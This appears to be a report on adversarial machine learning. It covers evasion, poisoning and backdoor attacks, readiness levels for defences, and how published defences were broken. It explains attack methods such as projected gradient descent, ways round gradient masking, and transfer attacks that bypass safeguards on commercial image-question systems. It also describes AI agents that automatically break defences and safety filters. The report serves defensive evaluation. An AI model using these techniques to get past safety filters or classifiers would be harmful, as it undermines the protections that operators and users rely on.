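# Are defences against attacks on machine learning ready for deployment? The evidence from security and autonomous driving

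## Adversarial attacks, defences and technology readiness levels

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A training algorithm builds such a system by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, so no programmer writes out the rules for recognising a face or a computer virus. The trained model usually works on inputs that resemble the examples, but it can fail badly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers demonstrated this on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, using changes to a picture that could be too slight for a person to notice.

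*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recounts this history and puts the literature at more than 11,000 preprints between 2021 and July 2024. Many of the attacks in this literature work, at least when tested by the researchers who proposed them. Someone who runs a fleet of cars or a malware scanner will also want to know whether there is a defence to install today and what evidence supports it.

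### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack alters the input of a model already in use. A person can normally still recognise the altered input, called an adversarial example, but the model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples can also be physical. One early attack used printed eyeglass frames that led face recognition systems to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples, or tampers with the training process itself. In one of the oldest cases, researchers trained a spam filter on messages labelled as spam but filled with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Such broad damage lowers the filter's overall accuracy, so the operator has a fair chance of noticing it. Poisoning that targets a few chosen inputs is much harder to detect.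 The attacker does not always need to control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect malware samples, and antivirus software then labels it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. BadNets, the first such attack (2017), put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a class chosen by the attacker. The model learned to link the patch with that class and assigned any image containing the patch to it. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor, because the test images do not contain the trigger.

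How dangerous an attack is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. Few real attackers do, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is very strong, but researchers make it to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, which avoids most of those queries, the attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack on it and tries the result on the real target. This often works because different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes. An adaptive attack is designed around the defence it has to overcome.

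Criminals have mostly used simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing adversarial perturbations. The sample may have missed more sophisticated attacks, because any that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

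### The attacker's optimisation problem

Research on evasion mostly starts from a piece of mathematics. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as a model's answer moves away from the correct one. Training changes the model to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input to make the loss large:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

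Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The expression in double bars is the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. A common limit is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. One can instead cap the overall size of the change or, as in a patch attack, allow any change within one small area.

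For a real network nobody can compute the exact maximum, so attackers search for a good approximation. The standard search is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the step in essentially this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The input after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and the step size is $\alpha$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ reduces each of these rates to its sign, plus or minus one. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

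For example, suppose an image of a stop sign has two pixels, with brightness 0.60 and 0.36, and a model classifies it as a stop sign if the score $s = 4x_1 - 6x_2$ is positive. The score is 2.40 − 2.16 = 0.24, so the model is correct. With the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient is about (−1.76, +2.64), so the attacker can increase the loss by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. With a step size of $\alpha$ = 0.02, the first step gives (0.58, 0.38) and a score of 0.04, which is still positive. A second step would give (0.56, 0.40), but if each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$ = 0.03, the projection moves the pixels back to (0.57, 0.39). The score is then 2.28 − 2.34 = −0.06, and the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

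The limit in this example lets the attacker shift the score by 0.03 × (4 + 6) = 0.30, which is more than the model's margin of 0.24. A real photograph has many thousands of pixels, each with some influence on the answer, so individually invisible changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

Projected gradient descent searches for input changes that make a model fail, but it can miss some that exist. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Only a certified defence avoids this problem, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee against every change within a stated limit.

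### Robustness and resilience

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual research on robustness as a single-round game. The defender knows what kind of change the attacker may make, trains a model to withstand it and releases the model. The attacker then makes the most damaging change within the agreed limit. The defender wins if the model's error stays below one threshold on attacked inputs and below another on clean ones.

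The rules do not cover other kinds of change, such as a shift in colour or a slight warp of the image. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark that covered a wide range of attacks and included defences designed to handle several kinds at once, or kinds unknown in advance. Against the worst attack in the set, the best defence had a robust accuracy of 3.3%.

They propose resilience as a further aim, and define it by what happens when a new attack appears:

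- The system still holds against the attacks it already knew.
- It has some resistance to the new one, though the tolerable error may be higher.
- Within a short, fixed time it recovers, and the error on the new attack falls to the level tolerated for old ones.
- Accuracy on clean inputs stays acceptable throughout.

This is a goal and not yet a method, and Dai and colleagues describe three obstacles. A deployed model receives attacked inputs without correct labels to learn from. An attacker who knows that the model learns from its inputs can poison the updates. Training on a new attack may also remove protection against an old one. Dai and colleagues outline an easier version of the problem, in which the defender finds out exactly how each new attack works, and report that no one had directly addressed even that. Still, a car stays on the road for a decade or more, so a defence that cannot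 be repaired looks like a poor choice, however well it did in its first test.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), treats robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of the whole system in use. A car may brake in time even though its camera model misread a sign, because a map or another sensor corrected the mistake. A model-level test covers one model alone, while a system-level test covers the complete vehicle or product. Results from one do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

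### The readiness scale

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) measure how close a technology is to use. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first scale in 1974, with seven levels. NASA adopted a nine-level scale in the 1990s and industry widely followed, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. ISO (2013), the international standards body, made the nine levels a formal standard, ISO 16290. The standard is meant mainly for space hardware, and ISO confirmed it in 2024.

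The middle column below closely follows the standard's wording in ECSS's *Adoption Notice of ISO 16290, Space systems* (2014), through which European space agencies and industry adopted the standard. The right-hand column loosely adapts that wording to a defence that protects a car's traffic-sign reader.

| Level | ISO 16290 | For a sign-reader defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Someone notices a property of models that a defence might use |
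| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | A proposed method, no results yet |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental proof of concept | First experiments on a few stored images |
| 4 | Functional verification in a laboratory environment | The complete method works on a standard image collection |
| 5 | Critical function verification in a relevant environment | It works on real signs and real camera footage |
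| 6 | Model demonstrates critical functions in a relevant environment | It works inside a representative driving system on a test track |
| 7 | Model demonstrates performance for the operational environment | It works in a prototype car under normal road conditions |
| 8 | Actual system completed and accepted for flight | The production car passes its acceptance tests with the defence on board |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" in successful operations | Customers' cars have run with it in service |

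ECSS allows a part to reach level 8 only after a complete system containing it has passed an acceptance review. A defence therefore cannot reach level 8 through tests of the model alone, however many images they use. According to NASA, a major improvement to a level 9 technology starts again at level 1, while the old design stays at level 9.

The original readiness scale was designed for hardware such as rocket parts, and several groups have adapted it for software that learns from data. The best developed version is *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), which adds a level 0 for purely theoretical work. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) compared readiness scales for algorithms, manufacturing and other fields, and found no other scale with a level 0. Each level has its own review and data requirements. Synthetic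 samples are enough at level 1, but level 4 requires real, representative data and a review that covers security and privacy. A whole system is rated at the level of its least mature part, so a car whose sign reader is at level 3 can be rated no higher than level 3, even if its encrypted radio link is excellent.

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by the TAID Working Group and published by the European Defence Agency, adapts this scale. It keeps the ten levels and adds military reviewers. At level 5, the new model runs alongside the old one without affecting any decision, so that engineers can observe it under realistic conditions. Once a system is in service, any component that is changed returns to level 7 or lower.

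That last rule is sensible, but it is in tension with resilience. Dai and colleagues want a repaired model in the field within a short, fixed time of a new attack, while the ladder requires every repair to go back through integration tests. A team defending a real product would have to meet both requirements, and neither document explains how.

### A scale without an opponent

The readiness scale has a more basic weakness when applied to defences. It grades how realistic the test environment is, but not whether anyone tried to defeat the technology. In NASA's own chart, *Technology Readiness Levels*, the wording for levels 4 and 5 differs by one word, with "laboratory" changed to "relevant". This is fine for a valve or a fuel cell, because stresses such as cold and vibration do not come from an attacker who studies the design and targets its weakest point.

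Attackers can adapt to a defence after it has been tested. Suppose a defence against false lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) works on a prototype car in normal traffic against last year's attack. It could qualify for level 7 on the technology readiness scale as written, yet someone who reads the published design might beat it in simulation within a week. Ordinary hardware rarely becomes less ready once engineers have proved it, but a new attack can suddenly lower a defence's readiness even though the defence hasn't changed.

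The versions of the technology readiness levels adapted for machine learning only partly account for deliberate attacks. At level 6, Lavin and colleagues require checks on how a model copes when the data in use differ from the data in development, but these checks address drift rather than attacks. The TAID Working Group calls for stress tests and for attention to IT security from level 1 onwards, but its material on toolkits for adversarial attacks is in a chapter separate from the scale's ten steps.

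The ratings are also less certain than a single digit suggests. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys the security of remotely controlled four-legged robots and gives readiness levels to 23 defences. Encrypted communication gets a 9 because a commercial robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, already uses it. Most defences for the robot's perception get a 5.

One of these is CARLO, which checks whether lidar points are consistent with how objects physically block one another from view. On data from self-driving cars, it cut the success rate of lidar spoofing from 80% to 2.3%. Sabouri notes that nobody has tried it on a walking robot, whose sensor sits lower and shakes with every step. The survey defines level 5 as validation in a relevant environment, so CARLO's rating of 5 may be fair for a car but is generous for a walking robot. Frequency hopping, a way to avoid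 radio jamming, is rated 8 but has not been tested on a quadruped either. Software that monitors a robot's behaviour during operation is rated 4 but listed in the group for levels 1 to 3.

Sabouri acknowledges that one assessor made all the ratings from published papers, with no second rater to check them, so they are informed estimates. Another assessor could reasonably change several by a level or two. The broad pattern would probably hold, because the gap between encryption and the perception defences is larger than that. One explanation for the gap, from Vassilev and colleagues, is that modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, while people adopt most machine learning defences because they appear to work. Even with a rating of 9, encryption protects the link to the robot but does nothing about a misleading object in front of its sensors.

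The readiness levels in later sections are this report's interpretation of the published tests. No second assessor has checked them, which is also a weakness of Sabouri's levels. A number alone would leave out too much, so four questions accompany each case.

1. What is the most realistic setting in which anyone has tested the defence: stored data, a physical component, a whole vehicle or product, or daily service?
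2. Did the attacker in the test know about the defence and adapt the attack to it?
3. What does the defence cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs, in false alarms and in delay?
4. Has anyone other than the authors confirmed the result?

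## Published defences and the attacks that broke them

Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 attacked 32 defences for image classifiers and broke 30 of them, wholly or in part. Most of the 32 had looked strong in their developers' own tests, for reasons that differed from study to study. Many research groups developed the defences, but only a few produced the attacks, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies.

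### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017, attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect the altered images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. The tests used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (70,000 greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object).

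Each detector faced up to three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to it. A limited-knowledge attacker knows only the detector's type and how it was trained, so develops an attack on a copy and transfers it to the original.

One detector added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten digits and trained the network to assign attacked images to it. It caught 98.5% of the images from a zero-knowledge attacker and classified half of the remainder correctly. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the defended network, and it succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

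Another detector was a separate network, so the attacker had to fool two models at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier. It keeps the raw score $c_j$ of every real class $j$ and adds one extra class for attacked images, with the score

$$c_{\text{extra}} = (1 + d)\,\max_j c_j$$

Here $d$ is the detector's score, which is positive for a suspicious image. Suppose the highest score among the original classes is 10. If $d$ is 0.3, the extra class scores 13, the highest of any class, and the system rejects the image. If the attacker lowers $d$ to −0.2, the extra class scores only 8 and the system accepts the image. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier therefore targets both networks at once, and this attack also succeeded every time.

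Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner also tried the two detectors described above on CIFAR-10, although their inventors had made no claims about that dataset. When set to catch 70% of attacks, the detectors also rejected 40% of ordinary images.

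The detectors had looked strong because they had learned to recognise the traces that particular attacks leave. An attacker who knows this can search for adversarial examples without those traces, but the search takes some skill. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a weak detector look robust, so a researcher who tries an informed attack in good faith can still miss the weakness.

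### Defences without a useful gradient, 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They included all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on a flaw in how they were tested, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Because they did not select for weak defences, their result is the best evidence in this early record of how often a published defence fails.

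The flaw is that a defence can disrupt the gradient that projected gradient descent follows. If the gradient is zero, wrong or random, the search stalls and the test shows a high robust accuracy, even though all the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call it obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence makes it unavoidable.

Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose the two-pixel stop sign from the previous section has brightness (0.60, 0.36) and score $s = 4x_1 - 6x_2$, and a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05 before passing it to the model. The model now receives (0.60, 0.35), and the score is 2.40 − 2.10 = 0.30, slightly safer than the 0.24 without the defence. If the attacker nudges the pixels to (0.59, 0.37), they round to the same values and the score does not change. The gradient is exactly zero, so projected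 gradient descent has no direction to follow and the defence appears perfect.

The way round it is to keep the rounding when computing the model's answer but to leave it out when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation. If $g$ is the defence's preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier behind it, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the attacker can use

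$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker replaces the staircase of the rounding function with a straight line. At the rounded input the loss has a gradient of about (−1.70, +2.55), so the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. One step of 0.03 gives (0.57, 0.39). The defence rounds this to (0.55, 0.40), the score falls to 2.20 − 2.40 = −0.20, and the model no longer recognises the stop sign. The attacker's image is the same one that fooled the undefended model in the previous section, so the rounding had kept the test from finding this adversarial example but had not removed it.

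Real defences of this type failed in the same way. One group had proposed five image transformations, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, which is rounding. To attack randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. The researchers who proposed one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. The table lists the cases where Athalye and colleagues report both the original figure and their own.

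| Defence | How it works | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, trained on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
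| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against thermometer encoding, because adding it to adversarial training made the model less robust. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, gave about 50% accuracy on its own at the same limit. The inventors had trained and tested the model against an attack that was too weak, and it learned to withstand only that attack. Their own results hinted at the problem, since adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

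Only two defences kept their stated accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked them, and both were forms of adversarial training. The better one still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

After 2018 it became normal to test a new defence with attacks adapted to it, but defences continued to fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen to show a variety of strategies, so the results do not give a failure rate for the whole literature, but they show that passing a test against an adaptive attack can be very weak evidence that a defence works. No single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded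 that someone has to fit the attack to each defence by hand.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the tester builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no restriction except the threat model. If the inventors then change the defence, the test starts again. The tester has to write a loss function that covers every part of the system, including any detector, and find a usable gradient through every step that blocks one. If the defence includes random steps, the tester has to average over the randomness. The attack must also run until it stops improving, which took Athalye and colleagues between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

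Several simple checks can reveal that an attack has stalled:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack.
- A larger permitted change should give a higher success rate, and an unlimited change should succeed on every image.
- Random guessing within the limit should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

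Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works. Failing one is good evidence that its reported accuracy is too high.

Combining the results of several attacks incorrectly can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 100. Each leaves an accuracy of 40%, so a paper that gives the result for only its "strongest attack" reports 40%. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image, reducing accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image separately. The choice of software also affects the result. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They recommend that inventors test new defences with attacks other than the customary ones, because the customary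 ones can make a defence look better than it is.

An assessor who followed only the wording of the readiness scale could have rated most of these defences 4, because the complete method had worked on a standard image collection. A rating of 2 seems fairer after an attack that reduces accuracy to zero, because the defence still has a concept but no longer has experimental proof of it. All the tests used stored images, and outsiders found the failures.

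### Backdoor defences repeat the pattern

Research on backdoors started later and has had less of this scrutiny. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

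These tests used old attacks. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common, and the newest of the five most popular dates from 2021. Most of the attacks also relied on wrong labels, which a careful person might spot in the training data. Few of the papers tried a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Many papers also leave out information a buyer would need. Fewer than half report how accurate the model still is on ordinary inputs, and few report running time.

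Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four types of network. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, NAD did best overall, cutting the attack success rate to about 25% while keeping accuracy at roughly 65–75% on most networks. On the larger ImageNet-1K dataset, NAD badly damaged accuracy. Only Metasift worked well there, holding attack success to 1% or less with an accuracy of 66–80%. But Metasift reduced accuracy to below 10% against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100.

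A practitioner could not pick a defence from this literature by choosing the best score, because the ranking changes with the images, the network and the trigger. The tests also used five existing attacks rather than ones designed to beat each defence, so even Metasift's good result is little evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who knows how it works.

Defences for language models have also been broken. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original tests had mostly found rates near zero.

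### AI agents that break defences

If every defence needs its own attack, the number of people who can write one limits how many defences are properly tested. The effort required also protects weak defences from lazy attackers. AI agents are now removing that limit on testing.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences. They searched ten years of preprints, found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code, and tried to run them. They could not get most of them to work within a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. These failures don't show whether the ideas were sound, but they are a poor sign for anyone hoping to install one of the defences. The 46 papers whose code did run gave 51 implementations, and the benchmark adds 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching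 exercises. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image. It breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the normal value.

The agent works in four stages, much as a human attacker would. It gets the defended model to run, makes it differentiable so that it can follow a gradient, tries a one-step attack, and extends this to many steps. In the first version of the study, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 51 real defences, it got 31 to run, made 22 differentiable, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11, or 21%. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. These obstacles are more about programming than security, so an agent that programs better should get past many of them.

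In the conference version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, while a group of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack on the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against a defence, because they may have run some defences with poor settings. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works, because many of the failures came from old code.

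These figures are for models from 2025. Newer models can improve the attack algorithms themselves. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers from MATS, Tübingen and Imperial College London gave agents a library of 33 known attacks on language models, a scoring program and a fixed amount of computing. Each agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it, read the results and tried again, about 100 times. Claude Opus 4.6's algorithms succeeded in 100% of attempts against a model trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning. Against a separate safety filter, the figures were 80% and 48%.

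Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning parts of known attacks, and new ideas were rare. Agents that started without the library did far worse. But recombination and tuning are a large part of what a human tester does. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That is no longer true for white-box attacks on language models, but it is less clear for older image defences. The models attacked in *Claudini* already had usable gradients, so the experiment did not include making someone else's code differentiable, the stage at which many of the 2025 attempts ended.

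*Claudini* argues that an automated search of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. This seems right, partly because the search is cheap. In the first *AutoAdvExBench* experiments, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If inventors don't run this test before publishing a defence, someone else may break it and not publish the result.

### The asymmetry argument

Athalye and colleagues explain the long run of failures by noting that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each may move up or down by as much as eight steps, the image has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted variants, far too many for a defender to test. A certified defence can cover them all with a proof, but Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect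 Prompt Injections*, note that such guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

For an attacker with the model's internal numbers and unlimited time, the argument holds, and the record since 2017 supports it. But it assumes that failed attempts cost nothing. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. One attempt will probably fail, while 100 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Now suppose that each failure also carries a 10% chance that someone notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

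$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 17\%$$

however patient the attacker is. The defence has not improved at all in this example, but the attacker's position is much worse. A defence that the white-box tests have "broken" might therefore still be worth having where attempts are visible or expensive. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) takes up this question for nine defences, asking whether they still help against a weaker, black-box opponent.

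Secrecy alone gives less protection than one might hope. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial systems that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to their internals. They ran projected gradient descent on freely available image models and relied on transfer, a technique from 2016. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or let through forbidden images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. In many of their scenarios the altered picture had to look ordinary to a human user, which limits what an attacker can change. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test pictures through a private account and release only the one that works, so the 100 attempts in the example above would go unseen.

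Developers of commercial language models have mostly stopped hoping for a complete defence and instead try to make attacks harder. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their own defences this way. They also found that small changes to an attack can defeat defences that do well on a fixed set of tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that one competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems, but also that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes.

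Athalye and colleagues would object to judging a defence by the effort needed to break it. They argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is fair when the effort is computing time, which is cheap to buy, and it is becoming fair for expert labour now that agents can do some of the work. It is less convincing when a faster computer cannot reduce the effort. Someone who wants to fool a car with a sticker has to fix it to a real sign in public, and the sticker must work at different distances and in changing light. However, an attacker who can afford the same model of car can practise on it first.

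## Adversarial training and certified defences for image models

Adversarial training and certified defences have the best record against attackers who know about the defence. The only two defences that survived the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues used adversarial training. Other designs have continued to fail. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut the accuracy of one from 62% to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. But adversarial training and certified defences protect only against changes within a limit that the defender chose beforehand, which a real attacker may exceed.

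### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training places the attacker's optimisation problem inside the model's own training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

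The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image.

The training loop approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their models roughly as follows:

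1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled images.
2. Add a small random change to each image, within a limit of 8/255 per colour value.
3. Attack each image in ten steps of 2/255, staying within the limit.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and mix in the loss on the originals so that ordinary accuracy does not fall too far.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce this loss.
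6. Discard the attacked images and start again with the next batch, because the old attacks may not fool the new parameters.

The two-pixel stop sign from the first section illustrates one round of adversarial training. The model had the score $4x_1 - 6x_2$, and the attacker changed the image from (0.60, 0.36) to (0.57, 0.39), which lowered the score to −0.06, so the model misclassified the sign. A training step on the attacked image, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about 4.294 and −5.799. This raises the attacked image's score to 0.19, and the model now classifies this stop sign correctly under every change of up to 0.03 per pixel.

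The same step can make the model misclassify other images. Suppose a speed-limit sign has the pixels (0.40, 0.28). The old model gave it a score of −0.08, correctly classifying it as not a stop sign, but the new model gives it +0.09 and classifies it as one. Training on the other images in the batch counteracts such errors. A model with millions of parameters can fit more of the images at once, but in practice it nearly always loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

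### The computing bill and a cheaper shortcut

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs far more data. Their best model learned from 300 million pictures made by an image generator, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Training it to sort pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Training the language model Llama 7B took about $4 \times 10^{22}$, by the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use.

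An obvious way to shorten adversarial training is to use one attack step instead of ten. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small network with more than twenty methods and no extra data. On CIFAR-10, the standard multi-step method with weight averaging took just under two hours and reached 50.5% robust accuracy. LIET, one of the best single-step methods, reached 50.0% in 43 minutes.

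Single-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand only the one-step attack. Its robust accuracy suddenly drops to almost zero while its ordinary accuracy stays high, so a team that watched only ordinary accuracy would miss the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast configuration collapsed in half of the runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and their robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, almost exactly the multi-step result.

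However, success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other images. Pan and Yao measured a robust accuracy of 47.8% on CIFAR-10 for N-FGSM, a popular single-step method. *SORA* (2026) applied N-FGSM to PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, and the model classified 74.9% of ordinary images correctly but only 1.9% of attacked ones. *SORA*'s own single-step method classified 35.5% of attacked images correctly. Someone training on medical scans or road scenes would therefore have to use a strong attack to check for a collapse in robust accuracy on their own data, even if the method did well in its original paper.

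Adversarial training requires extra computation only while the network is being trained. In a car or a camera, the finished network runs no slower than an undefended network of the same size.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Researchers compare adversarially trained models on RobustBench, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. This public leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. The organisers acknowledge that adaptive attacks are valuable, but consider them too slow to standardise. They instead restrict which models may enter, for example by excluding classifiers with zero gradients. An ordinary model with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images scores 0.00% under AutoAttack.

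*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026 and compared them with undefended models. The most robust model on each of the main tests dates from 2024.

| Test | Largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
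| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

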